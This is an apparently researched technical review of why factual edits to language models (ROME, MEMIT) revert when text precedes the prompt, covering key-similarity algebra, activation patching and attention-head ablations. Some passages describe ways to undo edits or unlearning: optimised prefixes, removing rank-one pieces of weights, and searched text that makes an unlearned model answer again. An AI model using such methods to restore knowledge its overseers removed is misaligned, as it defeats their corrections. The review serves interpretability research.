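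The last row also gives some evidence about the effect of distance between the wrong word and the question, which no one seems to have tested in edited models. Putting twenty sentences between them reduced the harm by about a third. But it made almost no difference on birthplace questions, with a fall of 98.4 points instead of 99.5.

#### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a similar effect, which they call contextual entrainment, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. A model assigns a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. A single unrelated word such as "Promotion" is enough to produce the effect. The probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, although it usually started very low. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

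Their test on capital cities measured the effect on facts the model recalls well. Before asking Llama-3.1-8B for a country's capital, they gave it a sentence about another country's capital. On average, that other capital rose from about 1,757th to 38th among the model's predictions, while the correct capital stayed first.

The correct answer's lead over the wrong one fell from 10.76 to 7.69 logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The wrong answer's probability relative to the correct one therefore rose about 20-fold. An increase of that size can't overturn a strongly memorized fact, but it could reverse an edit if the new answer were less than 20 times as probable as the original.

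The effect may also change as models grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared models from two families, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest were four times more resistant to false claims than the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens. If edited models behave the same way, larger ones could be more likely to revert after a bare repetition of the original answer, but less likely to revert after a false sentence. Xie and colleagues' results can't settle this. From the 7B to the 14B Qwen model, the reversion rate after repetition rose from 30.73 to 79.49 percent with MEMIT but fell from 52.60 to 48.72 percent with ROME, and the selected cases differed.

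### A control with a third answer

A simple control would help separate copying from recall: replace the original answer in the prefix with a third answer of the same type. After the edit from Apple to Amazon, one prefix would ask "Does Tim Cook work for Apple?" and another "Does Tim Cook work for Google?" The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(o \mid a_o, p) - P(w \mid a_w, p)$$

Here $w$ is the third answer, $p$ is the prompt, and $a_o$ and $a_w$ are matching prefixes that name the original answer and the third answer, respectively. Both probabilities come from the edited model. If the model only copies the answer named in the prefix, it should output "Google" after the second question about as often as it outputs "Apple" after the first, and $\Delta$ should be near zero. A large positive $\Delta$ would suggest that the old fact also contributes to the "Apple" answers.

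The third answer would need careful matching, because even a model that has never heard of Jalil Lespert may be more likely to guess from his name alone that his mother tongue is "French" than "Finnish". Repeating the test on facts that the model didn't know before the edit would show how much of $\Delta$ comes from such guesses. Running the same prefixes on the unedited model would also help.

No one appears to have run a control that gives edited models a context naming a third answer, neither the original nor the new one. Xie and colleagues tested only prefixes that name the original answer. CHED has sentences naming the original and the new answer, but none naming a third.

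Much of the material already exists, however. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built 7,642 examples for studying copying in unedited models. Each example puts a wrong answer in two sentences, one relevant and one irrelevant. Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, for instance, but the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. Some wrong answers are the same type as the true one, and others are not, such as "Dublin" when the true answer is a continent.

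Farahani and colleagues also pushed a model toward recall by averaging its hidden states for each kind of sentence, taking the difference, and adding a scaled copy of that difference at the wrong answer's tokens. In Gemma2-2B, this raised the share of correct answers after a false statement from near zero to 66 percent on one question set. The starting rate was low partly because they had kept only questions on which the model could produce both answers, and had instructed it to copy an answer from the context if it found one.

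The same intervention could help identify the cause of reversion in an edited model. If suppressing copying made the model answer "Amazon" again, copying was probably the cause. If the model still answered "Apple", the old fact would be the more likely cause. Switching off the attention heads responsible for entrainment offers a similar test. When Niu and colleagues turned off 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, the wrong capital's average rank fell back to about 1,290th. This test would also help interpret the heads that Xie and colleagues link to reversion, which may be reading the original answer from the prefix.

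Two existing tests come somewhat closer to the control. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) puts both the old and the new answer in the prompt and tells the edited model to discuss the subject before choosing. Since the model could copy either answer, copying alone is less likely to favor the old one. But the model's discussion adds text that could influence its choice.

The other test uses two challenges that Ma and colleagues wrote and Cao and colleagues reused. The first is a request to think again because the new answer can't be right, and it doesn't include the original answer. The second includes the old fact and an apology for the mistake, written as if by the model. If the original answer came back after the first one, the model could not have copied it from the challenge. But Cao and colleagues measured only whether the model kept the new answer, not what it answered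 instead.

### When the prompt does not contain the answer

Other experiments show that edited models can revert to the original answer even when it isn't in the prompt. This happened when the prompt included Wikipedia passages from which Ma and colleagues had deleted the answer, although the passages still contained other clues.

The trained prefix of Baser and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because it couldn't contain the answer to each test question. Across three models and five editors, it restored the earlier prediction for 80.07 percent of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens did so for 49.0 percent. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports a similar result without a prefix. Removing 10 percent of the weights in the edited layer made GPT-2 XL rank the original answer above the new one for 82 percent of the ROME edits not used to choose those weights.

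These results are hard to explain by copying, so much of the old information must survive an edit. But Baser and colleagues optimised their prefixes to bring it out, and a Wikipedia summary or a question may not work the same way. Their prefixes also improved factual recall in unedited models, from 35.8 to 55.1 percent on average, so they may help a model retrieve facts in general as well as weaken the edit.

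## Why a prefix can weaken an edit: the associative-memory account

A prefix can bring back the original answer without containing it. The usual explanation treats the matrix that ROME edits as an associative memory, which stores each edit under one key. Text before the subject changes the key, and the changed key may retrieve only part of the edit.

### How much of the edit a key retrieves

ROME replaces $W$ with $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. Multiplying by a different key $k$ and inserting the formula for $\Lambda$ gives

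$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \rho\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho = \frac{k^T C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first term, $Wk$, is the unedited matrix's output for the same key. The expression in brackets is the full correction, which is scaled by the key similarity $\rho$. If the keys match exactly, $\rho = 1$ and the output is $v_*$. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the prefix has barely changed $Wk$, the output is about 60 percent old value and 40 percent new.

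Keys for different subjects have much in common, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of the directions they share. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same coefficient and shows that it is a scaled dot product of "whitened" keys, meaning keys rescaled to vary equally in every direction. In Llama 3, the whitened keys of different facts are mostly close to perpendicular, while the raw keys are not. The coefficient can exceed 1 or fall below zero, so it isn't strictly a fraction.

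A prefix changes the key through attention in the layers up to the edited one. Because $\rho$ is linear in $k$, its average over the 50 random prefixes that ROME uses is exactly 1. But ROME does not constrain $\rho$ to stay near 1 after a long passage or a sentence about the iPhone.

Yan and colleagues describe the edit as a patch that counters the old knowledge but leaves it in place. For ROME this follows from the algebra, since subtracting the added term gives back $W$ exactly. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the patch without knowing what the edit was. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and discarded the largest ones. In GPT-2 XL, discarding one piece restored the model's original next token for 87 percent of 310 edits, and discarding eleven raised this to 94.5 percent. In Llama 3 it took fifteen pieces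 to reach 80 percent, and in Qwen2.5 the rate never exceeded 63 percent. In GPT-2 XL, at least, the edit is large enough to stand out as almost a separate component.

### A worked example

Suppose that before the edit, the logit for "Apple" is 2 higher than the logit for "Amazon", which makes "Apple" about seven times as probable. Suppose also that the full edit raises the logit for "Amazon" by 6 relative to "Apple". If this shift is proportional to $\rho$, the logit for "Amazon" minus the logit for "Apple" is $6\rho - 2$ after the edit, so the edit holds when $\rho$ is greater than 1/3.

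A prefix about Apple's products may also directly make "Apple" more likely. If it adds 1 logit to "Apple", "Amazon" leads by $6\rho - 3$ logits, so "Amazon" wins only if $\rho$ exceeds 1/2. The table gives the lead of "Amazon" in logits, and a negative number means that "Apple" wins.

| Key similarity | Prefix only changes the key | Prefix also adds 1 logit to "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
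| 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

In general, let $A$ be the original answer's lead before the edit, $B$ the shift from the full edit, and $d$ whatever the prefix itself adds to the original answer relative to the new one. The edit holds when

$$\rho > \frac{A + d}{B}$$

The lead shrinks steadily as $\rho$ falls, but the model's top answer changes all at once when $\rho$ crosses the threshold. A test that checks only the top answer can't show how close an edit is to failing. ROME's optimization also does little to build in a margin, because a larger shift barely improves the objective once the new answer's probability is near 1.

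### Why related text can do more harm

At a key similarity of 0.4, the example edit still works after a prefix that only changes the key, but fails after one that also favors "Apple". Related text can therefore undo an edit when unrelated text does not, even if both change the key by the same amount.

The sign of $d$ also fits the pattern in CHED. Sentences about entities related to the original answer should make $d$ positive, and they did the most damage, while those about entities related to the new answer should make it negative and usually did the least. With $d = -1$, the example edit would still hold at a similarity as low as 1/6. When the prefix names a rival answer, $d$ can be larger. In Niu and colleagues' test on capital cities, naming a wrong capital cut the correct one's lead by about 3 logits, and an effect of that size would raise the threshold in the example to 5/6.

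Related text might also lower $\rho$ more than unrelated text does, but the evidence for this is indirect. Park and colleagues found that prefixes made from the subject and the two answers spread the value vectors more widely than neutral openings such as "Therefore". A wider spread means the prefixes change the layer's output more, but they don't necessarily move the key further from the edited one. No one seems to have measured key similarity with CHED's sentences as prefixes.

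They also found that editing with MEMIT moves the value vectors for different prefixes further apart. The account predicts something like this. For two prefixes with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, ROME's formula gives

$$\hat{W}k_1 - \hat{W}k_2 = W(k_1 - k_2) + (\rho_1 - \rho_2)(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The last term exists only after the edit. Yan and colleagues found that value vectors are much longer after a ROME edit than before it, so this term can be large.

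### Robustness and specificity

Yan and colleagues say a good edit must be robust and specific. A robust edit works for every key that represents the edited fact, whatever the wording or preceding text. Each of those keys must therefore be similar enough to $k_*$ for the correction to overcome the original answer's lead. A specific edit leaves other facts alone, so keys that represent anything else must be dissimilar enough from $k_*$ that the leaked correction doesn't change their answers.

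They express both requirements as limits on the unscaled similarity $\beta = k^T C^{-1} k_*$. Keys for the edited fact need a $\beta$ of at least $\beta_{\min}$, and for all other keys the size of $\beta$ must stay at or below $\beta_{\max}$:

$$\beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{o^*} - w_o)^T W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}, \qquad \beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{o^*}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

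Here $\epsilon_1$ is the original answer's lead before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, and $\epsilon_3$ is the lead another fact's correct answer has over the new answer. The vectors $w$ convert the model's final state into a score for each answer, and attention passes the value on through the matrix $W_V$.

The requirements conflict because the length of $v_*$ appears in both denominators. A longer $v_*$ allows the edit to take effect on keys that match it poorly, but also on more keys that belong to other facts.

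The worked example shows how this can leave no edit size that works. Suppose a long passage lowers the key similarity for Tim Cook to 0.2. To overcome the original answer's 2-logit lead, the full edit must shift the answer by more than 10 logits. Now suppose another executive's key has a similarity of 0.4 to the edited one, and that person's real employer leads "Amazon" by 3 logits. The edit leaves that answer unchanged only if its full shift is less than 7.5 logits, which is too small to change the answer for Tim Cook.

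Meeting $\beta_{\min}$ is necessary for a robust edit but doesn't guarantee one, because the formula assumes that $v_*$ points in the most useful direction. Staying below $\beta_{\max}$ guarantees that another fact is safe, but a fact whose key is above the limit may also be unharmed.

How often the conflict arises depends on how close the keys of different subjects are. Hu and colleagues compared 128 CounterFact facts and found that most pairs had a similarity near zero, but a few had very high values. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky scored above 0.95, and 1.00 in GPT-J. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also scored 1.00 in GPT-J.

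These extreme cases are probably weak evidence about ROME, which edits a middle layer. The two members of each pair seem to end in the same token, and in GPT-J's first layer the key depends only on that token, because the model runs attention and the MLP in parallel. In later layers, the key can also reflect earlier tokens through attention, so it can differ between the two Vladimirs.

Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for close matches. The closest match to Michael Jordan's key was in a basketball passage ending with the name "Kobe", and the closest to the BMW Z3's was in a passage ending with the Toyota Celica. These similarities are understandable, but an edit to Jordan's sport shouldn't change Kobe Bryant's. The match scores, such as 3,898.8 for Jordan and Kobe, are unscaled, so they don't show what fraction of an edit would carry over to the match.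 A search of that size is also bound to find some unusually close pairs.

The conflict may be easier to reduce than the two limits suggest. In *SUIT*, Park and colleagues split each key into a part that varies between entities and a part that is similar across most of them. On prompts about neighboring subjects, the shared part accounted for 68 percent of MEMIT's change to the layer's output and 81 percent of AlphaEdit's, measured by squared length. On the edited prompts, it accounted for 28 and 46 percent. Much of the leakage therefore comes through a part of the key that does little to identify the subject. Removing most of that part before the edit cut its share of the change on neighboring subjects to 2 percent.

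### How far real prefixes move the key

Yan and colleagues measured key similarity in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, using 100 CounterFact records. They scaled the results so that the subject's original key scored 1. When 512 tokens of random Wikipedia text preceded the subject, the similarity fell to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rephrasing the subject, for instance as "Republic of Slovenia", usually lowered it to less than 0.4. Shuffling the subject's tokens had the same effect, and some of the resulting keys were no closer to the original than random keys.

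A range of 0.2 to 0.9 would put some edits below the example's threshold of 1/3 and leave others well above it. That fits ROME's modest losses after the same kind of text.

The results for rephrased subjects fit the account less well. ROME still produced the new answer for about 61 to 63 percent of them, although their similarity was usually below 0.4. Either most edits have low thresholds, meaning that a full shift is more than two and a half times the original answer's lead, or key similarity leaves out something important. Low thresholds are plausible, given how long the edited value vectors are. ROME succeeded on only 13 to 14 percent of shuffled subjects, but those failures are less of a concern because a shuffled subject such as "ia Sloven" no longer clearly names a country.

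The published figures show the overall spread of similarities and the overall success rates, but don't link the two for individual edits. Plotting whether each edit survived against its key similarity would test the threshold directly. If the account is right, most failures should occur at low similarity, and edits to facts stored strongly in the model should fail after a smaller drop in similarity.

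### Edits that work only after a prefix

A fault in ROME's code provided a nearly direct test of this account. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated why a single edit sometimes ruined a model. They found that the code used two different keys in the denominator of the update, one averaged over prefixes and one from the subject with no prefix. This did little harm when the keys were similar, but when they hardly matched, the denominator was close to zero and the update became very large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for the destructive ones.

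In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the destructive edits had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can't receive information from any other token, and in these models its key is very different from the key of the same word later in a text.

When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the models no longer collapsed. But these edits now usually failed on the bare prompt, because its key didn't match the one that ROME had used. Placing a random prefix before the prompt made them work:

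| Model | New answer on the bare prompt | New answer after a random prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7% | 91.3% |

This strongly supports the idea that an edit depends on a matching key. The prefixes were random and came from the set used for the edit, so they couldn't have helped by hinting at the new answer. Added text broke edits in other experiments, but here it rescued them, as the account predicts when the prefixed key is the one that matches.

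These cases are unusual, however. Llama-2's destructive edits involved subjects that end with a period, and CounterFact has only 21 of them. Matching the key also didn't make the edits work for every wording. With the random prefix, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to only 17 percent of paraphrased prompts, compared with 42 percent for normal edits.

### Several layers and many edits

The formula for $\rho$ describes one edit in one layer. When MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, a prefix can weaken the correction by a different amount in each, and this weakening carries into the layers above.

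After many edits, a key can also retrieve parts of corrections meant for other facts. Hu and colleagues show that after repeated ROME edits, the change to a fact's value is a sum over the other edits, each weighted by how similar its key is to that fact's key. A prefix that moves a key away from its own edit may move it closer to some of the others. This could help explain why Dai and colleagues found that five irrelevant tokens harmed Llama-2 much more after 1,000 edits than after ten, though they didn't test this explanation.

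### The path from the edited layer to the answer

Yan and colleagues assume that the value returned by the edited layer reaches the answer through a single attention layer. They acknowledge that in a real model it passes through many more layers, but argue that the direct path matters most. Later layers can strengthen or cancel part of the correction, so the shift in logits need not be proportional to $\rho$. There could still be a threshold, but it wouldn't follow the simple formula.

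A prefix could also weaken an edit through the direct path without changing the key. The final token divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, and 512 extra tokens may leave less for the subject. The proof by Yan and colleagues drops the attention weight on the subject from the calculation because it can't exceed 1. If a prefix halved this weight, the full shift in the example would fall from 6 logits to 3, and the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. The original answer's lead might shrink too, since the model recalls that answer partly through the same path.

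### Why the original answer and not a third one

A low key similarity explains why the new answer loses strength, but not which answer replaces it. The original answer is the likely replacement, because $Wk$ remains in the output and the unedited model ranked that answer first. But a third answer can replace it if the edit makes the original answer less likely as well as making the new one more likely.

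Suppose the full edit adds 3 logits to "Amazon" and subtracts 3 from "Apple", and that "Google" was half a logit behind "Apple" before the edit. "Google" then ranks first whenever $\rho$ is between 1/6 and 1/2. If the edit instead added all 6 logits to "Amazon" and left "Apple" unchanged, "Google" would never rank first.

ROME's objective doesn't specify how much of the shift should come from raising the new answer and how much from lowering the old one. One example from *SUIT* suggests that the two effects are hard to separate. In an edit that made Apple the developer of Chrome, Park and colleagues looked for one direction that would raise "Apple" and another that would lower "Google", but each direction did some of both.

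In practice, models often give a third answer or no answer at all, as the passage tests by Ma and colleagues showed. Even when Youssef and colleagues removed the edit from Llama 3, about 14 percent of the next tokens matched neither the original output nor the edited one, though discarding parts of the matrix may itself have done some damage.

When the original answer does return, components outside the edited layer may contribute. Xie and colleagues found that their prefixes weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did little to strengthen the original there. Attention heads in higher layers supplied the original answer instead.

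## What happens inside the model when an edit fails

If a prefix changes the key, the edited layer adds less of the new answer at the subject's last token. This explains why the new answer, "Amazon", gets weaker, but not how the original answer, "Apple", reaches the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Xie and colleagues traced that route in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They studied only cases where a prefix naming the original answer had brought it back.

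### Swapping hidden states between two runs

Their main tool was activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run to see how the output changes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the edited model on the bare prompt, such as "The President of the United States is". The model gives the new answer, Donald Trump.
2. Run it again with the prefix "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front. The model returns to Biden.
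3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer replace one token's hidden state with the state that the same token had in the second run.
4. Record the probabilities of both answers, then do the same at every other layer.

They tried this at the subject's last token ("States") and at the prompt's last token ("is"). The patched run contains no prefix, so the prefix can affect the output only through the swapped state.

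Swaps in the early layers at the subject's last token clearly lowered the probability of the new answer, but it remained more probable than the original. Swaps at the prompt's last token mattered mainly in the late layers, where they made the original answer more probable than the new one.

Part of the second result was inevitable, because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the prompt's last token, and copying that state also copies the reverted answer. The early swaps at this token are more informative. They had little effect, so the original answer apparently reaches this token only in the later layers.

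### The new answer at the subject

To see what the prefix does at the subject, Xie and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector $h$ from the middle of the model:

$$P_{LL}(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)_t$$

Here $t$ is a token and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each token. The result roughly indicates which words the vector makes more likely at that point. It is least reliable in early layers, whose states are less like the final states that $W_U$ normally converts into scores.

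They defined an inhibition score, $-\log P_{LL}(o^* \mid h)$, which is high when the new answer is improbable. At the subject's last token, the prefix raised this score in the earlier layers, roughly 5 to 15 in Llama 3. The original answer still ranked below the new one in those layers. They concluded that the prefix suppresses the new answer at the subject without promoting the original.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, because patching and the logit lens gave the same result. The second half is less certain, because the ranking test compared the original answer with the new one after a prefix, but did not compare the original answer's rank with and without the prefix. The prefix may have strengthened the original answer without ranking it above the new one.

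Baser and colleagues measured the weakening of the edit more directly, using their trained prefix and models edited with MEMIT. At each edited layer, they multiplied the weight change by the key at the subject's last token and took the length of the result:

$$\|\Delta W^{(l)} k^{(l)}\|_2$$

This is the size of what the edit adds at layer *l*. Summed over the edited layers, it fell by 82 percent in GPT-2 XL, 87 percent in GPT-J and 64 percent in Llama 3 with the prefix. The weights were the same with and without the prefix, so the change in the key must have caused the drop. This is good evidence that a prefix can weaken an edit in the way the associative-memory account describes, although ordinary text may weaken edits less than this optimized prefix.

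However, the edit weakened about as much for facts where the original answer did not come back, so weakening alone does not explain reversion.

Another of their measurements suggests a reason. They compared the edited and unedited models' final-layer hidden states at the prompt's last token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Without the prefix, the similarity was between 0.66 and 0.80. When both models were given the same prefix, it was about 0.99, so the edited model behaved almost exactly like the unedited one. If the prefix also changes the unedited model's answer to some questions, the edited model will give that changed answer too, which the test will count as a failure to recover the fact.

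### Attention heads in the late layers

The prompt's last token receives information from earlier tokens only through attention, so the late attention layers are the obvious place to look for the source of the original answer. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the input and output of each component at that token. In some late attention layers, including layer 27 of Llama 3, the original answer was much more probable in the output than in the input.

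The original answer was always less probable in an MLP's output than in its input. This doesn't show that the MLPs work against the original answer, because an MLP's input contains everything that earlier layers have added, while its output contains only its own addition. An MLP could therefore support the original answer and still show a lower probability for it in the output.

The researchers next ran an ablation, which disables a component to see whether the effect depends on it. They set the output of the selected attention layers to zero in the run with the prefix, then repeated the swap at the prompt's last token. The original answer no longer overtook the new one.

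They then scored each head by the logit-lens probability of the original answer in its output and set every head that scored above 0.1 to zero. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, only six of the 1,024 heads appear to have scored that high. The table gives the average probability of each answer after the prefix, in percent, with and without the ablation.

| Model | Editor | Original answer | New answer |
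|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.17 → 35.58 | 16.49 → 20.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 56.90 → 37.36 | 15.68 → 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.83 → 36.52 | 11.84 → 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.54 → 32.40 | 12.21 → 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.71 → 39.99 | 13.99 → 21.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.03 → 37.25 | 13.79 → 22.24 |

The ablation greatly weakened the original answer but only partly restored the edit. In every row, the original answer is still more probable on average than the new one. The gap is smallest for Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT, at about 6 points.

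Disabling the heads in Llama 3 with ROME lowered the original answer's probability by 21.6 points but raised the new answer's by only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words. If every word except the original answer had gained in proportion to its earlier probability, the new answer would have risen to about 25 percent instead of 20.7. This rough calculation from averages suggests that disabling the heads made "Apple" less likely without doing much to promote "Amazon". By the same calculation, the new answer gained more than its proportional share in three of the four Qwen rows.

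We would expect a partial effect if the prefix both weakens the edit at the subject and causes late heads to supply the original answer. Disabling those heads can stop them from supplying it, but doesn't repair the edit. Heads that scored just below 0.1 may also supply some of the original answer, and later layers may compensate for the missing heads. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes earlier evidence of such self-repair, in which disabling one layer makes later layers contribute more and partly restores the output.

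The experiment also lacks a control. Xie and colleagues chose heads whose output favored the original answer, but they don't report what happens when the same number of randomly chosen late heads are set to zero. Some of the drop could come from disrupting the model in general. The layer ablation lacks a comparable control too.

### Directions inside a head

A head's output passes through a matrix before it joins the hidden state, and singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate directions. The head's output $z$ is then a weighted sum of these directions:

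$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$$

Each left singular vector $u_i$ is a fixed direction, and its weight $\lambda_i$ depends on the input. Xie and colleagues removed one direction at a time and recorded how far the logit-lens probability of the original answer fell. They kept the 5 or 10 percent of directions whose removal lowered that probability most. Five percent is about six directions per head in Llama 3.

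They first checked what these directions encode. In head 20 of layer 27, after a ROME edit, the top 5 percent of directions alone put the original answer among the five most probable tokens in 64.4 percent of cases, and the new answer in 4.6 percent. The heads differ widely, and in head 27 of layer 23 the figures were 6.1 and 0 percent.

The gap between the two answers arises partly because the directions were chosen for their effect on the original answer. A fairer comparison would choose a second set of directions for their effect on the new answer and test how well they encode it.

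They then removed the directions while the model ran. In Llama 3 with ROME, removing the top 5 percent lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4 to 52.8 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.1 to 20.5 percent. Removing 10 percent brought them to 48.6 and 22.7 percent. Across all the models and both editors, removing 10 percent lowered the original answer's probability by 8 to 13 points, compared with 16 to 25 points when they removed whole heads.

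In Llama 3, however, this smaller intervention raised the new answer's probability more than disabling whole heads did (6.5 points against 4.2 with ROME). This may be because whole heads also carry some support for the new answer. But the two tests started from slightly different probabilities, so they may have used different cases, and on Qwen2.5 disabling whole heads usually helped the new answer more.

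### Late attention when an edit works

Late attention also carries the answer when an edit succeeds. *One Mask to Rule Them All* measured how much each component adds to the answer's score on prompts with no prefix. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 for the original answer in the unedited model. Attention in the following layers also added far more than in the unedited model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the main increase came later, in attention layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer contributed about as much as they had for the original fact.

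Cao and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They estimated how much each component changed the log probability of an answer, for four kinds of editing in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to raising the new answer's probability. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers together lowered the probability of the original answer.

The drop in the log probability of "Apple" may be partly an artifact of the measure. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a component that only raises "Amazon" also lowers "Apple". These estimates are also observational, since Cao and colleagues did not disable the components to check them.

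Neither study made these measurements with distracting text before the prompt. Together with the patching results, though, the measurements suggest that late attention is a general route for answers to reach the final token, rather than a special mechanism for bringing back old facts. When the edit works, this route mostly carries the new answer from the subject. After a prefix, the new answer is weaker there, and the prefix may supply a competing answer.

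The heads that Xie and colleagues found in Llama 3 are consistent with this account. Five of the six heads they analyzed after ROME edits also appear in their analysis of MEMIT edits. Both editors change only MLP weights, so neither changed the weights of these heads.

### Attention to related entities

Most of CHED's related-entity sentences don't contain the original answer, and Park and colleagues measured how much attention Llama 3 pays to the related entity in each sentence. They took the attention from the last token to each prefix token $t_i$ at the last step of producing the answer, and averaged it over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer:

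$$\bar{A}_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{\ell,h}(t_i, t_{\mathrm{last}})$$

They then counted how often the related entity received more attention than anything else in the prefix. For entities related to the subject, this happened in 54.9 percent of cases both before and after MEMIT edits. The share fell from 61.8 to 59.1 percent for entities related to the original answer and rose from 67.1 to 68.5 percent for those related to the new answer. The model therefore already focused on these words before the edit, and MEMIT barely changed that.

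They compare these figures with a chance level of 21 percent, the share of a sentence's tokens that belong to the entity. That baseline is probably too low because they added up the attention to all the tokens in a name, which favors long names over short words. A better comparison is the 40.6 percent of cases in which random words received the most attention in the unedited model.

Park and colleagues argue that attention to these entities helps explain why edits fail. At first, the figures seem to agree across editors. The table gives percentages for sentences related to the original answer.

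| Editor | Entity receives the most attention | Success without a prefix | Success after the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEEP | 72.7 | 73.5 | 56.0 |
| PMET | 69.8 | 79.1 | 57.6 |
| MEMIT | 59.1 | 90.9 | 72.7 |
| EMMET | 54.3 | 94.2 | 90.5 |

The more often the related entity received the most attention, the lower the method's success rate after the prefixed sentence. But the methods' success rates follow the same order without the prefix, when no related entity is present. The sentence lowered success by almost the same amount for JEEP (17.5 points) and MEMIT (18.2 points), despite the large difference in attention. EMMET lost much less, but its edits had badly damaged the model.

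Comparing kinds of words also gives little support to the idea that attention causes edits to fail. Entities related to the new answer received the most attention and did the least harm. After MEMIT edits, moving the sentence to a user turn raised the attention figure for random words from 44.7 to 60.8 percent, but success with those words fell by only 3 points. For entities related to the original answer, attention rose less, from 59.1 to 69.7 percent, but success fell by 12.6 points.

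An attention weight shows where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on. A head can attend strongly to "soccer" and help the edit, or attend weakly to "FIBA" and harm it. An average over 1,024 heads can also hide the few that matter. To show that attention to the related entity causes the failure, researchers would have to block that attention and check whether the new answer returns.

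### Copying or recalling in the late layers

The late heads that Xie and colleagues describe as carrying the original knowledge could have copied the original answer from the prefix, since every prefix contained it. The logit lens can't distinguish copying from recall, because both produce an output that favors the original answer, such as "Biden". Niu and colleagues showed that unedited models have heads that copy words from the prompt in this way.

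More recent work on copying makes this explanation easier to test. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The true but irrelevant first sentence raises the score of "Tokyo" relative to "Beijing". They kept cases in which the correct answer's lead shrank by at least 0.5 logits, and the average drop was 3.86 logits. They then searched for the 80 attention heads whose removal best restored the lead.

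They did this for 19 kinds of relation. A single set of heads, found on a mixture of relations, restored 146 percent of the lost lead on average, so the correct answer ended up further ahead than without the distracting sentence. Sets found separately for each relation restored 140 percent. Heads that turned up in few of the separate searches restored only 8 percent. The figures above 100 percent are probably because the search rewarded any increase in the lead. The heads may also do more than copy. Still, the results suggest that one shared set handles much of the copying across different kinds of facts.

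Disabling that set of heads in an edited model would be a good test for copying. The search that found them used no edits, so the test would avoid the problem of choosing heads by how strongly they favor the original answer. No one appears to have run this test or checked whether the set includes the heads that Xie and colleagues found.

There is also evidence that the late layers can recall an original answer that isn't in the prompt. Baser and colleagues applied the logit lens to an edited model with their trained prefix in place. The original answer became more probable through the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model, and its final probability was higher than in the unedited model. They did not separate attention from MLPs in this test, so it doesn't show that the same heads were responsible.

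A second experiment by Xie and colleagues may support the same conclusion. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget particular topics and kept the questions that it then refused to answer. For each question, they searched for text that, when added to the prompt, made the model answer again. Attention heads in the late layers again favored the original answer. Removing the top 10 percent of directions in these heads lowered the original answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 percent. But the search could have put parts of the answer into the added text, and it produced only 50 usable examples.

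CHED's original-related sentences would be a better test, because they are ordinary text and most of them don't contain the answer. In one example from Park and colleagues, "Apple" becomes more probable in the later layers after the question about the iPhone. The head can't have copied "Apple" from the prompt. It could have recalled Tim Cook's employer from the subject's hidden state, where some of the old association survives, or picked up "Apple" from the hidden state at "iPhone", which may contain information about the phone's maker. In the second case, the model would be recalling a fact about the iPhone rather than the edited fact about Cook.

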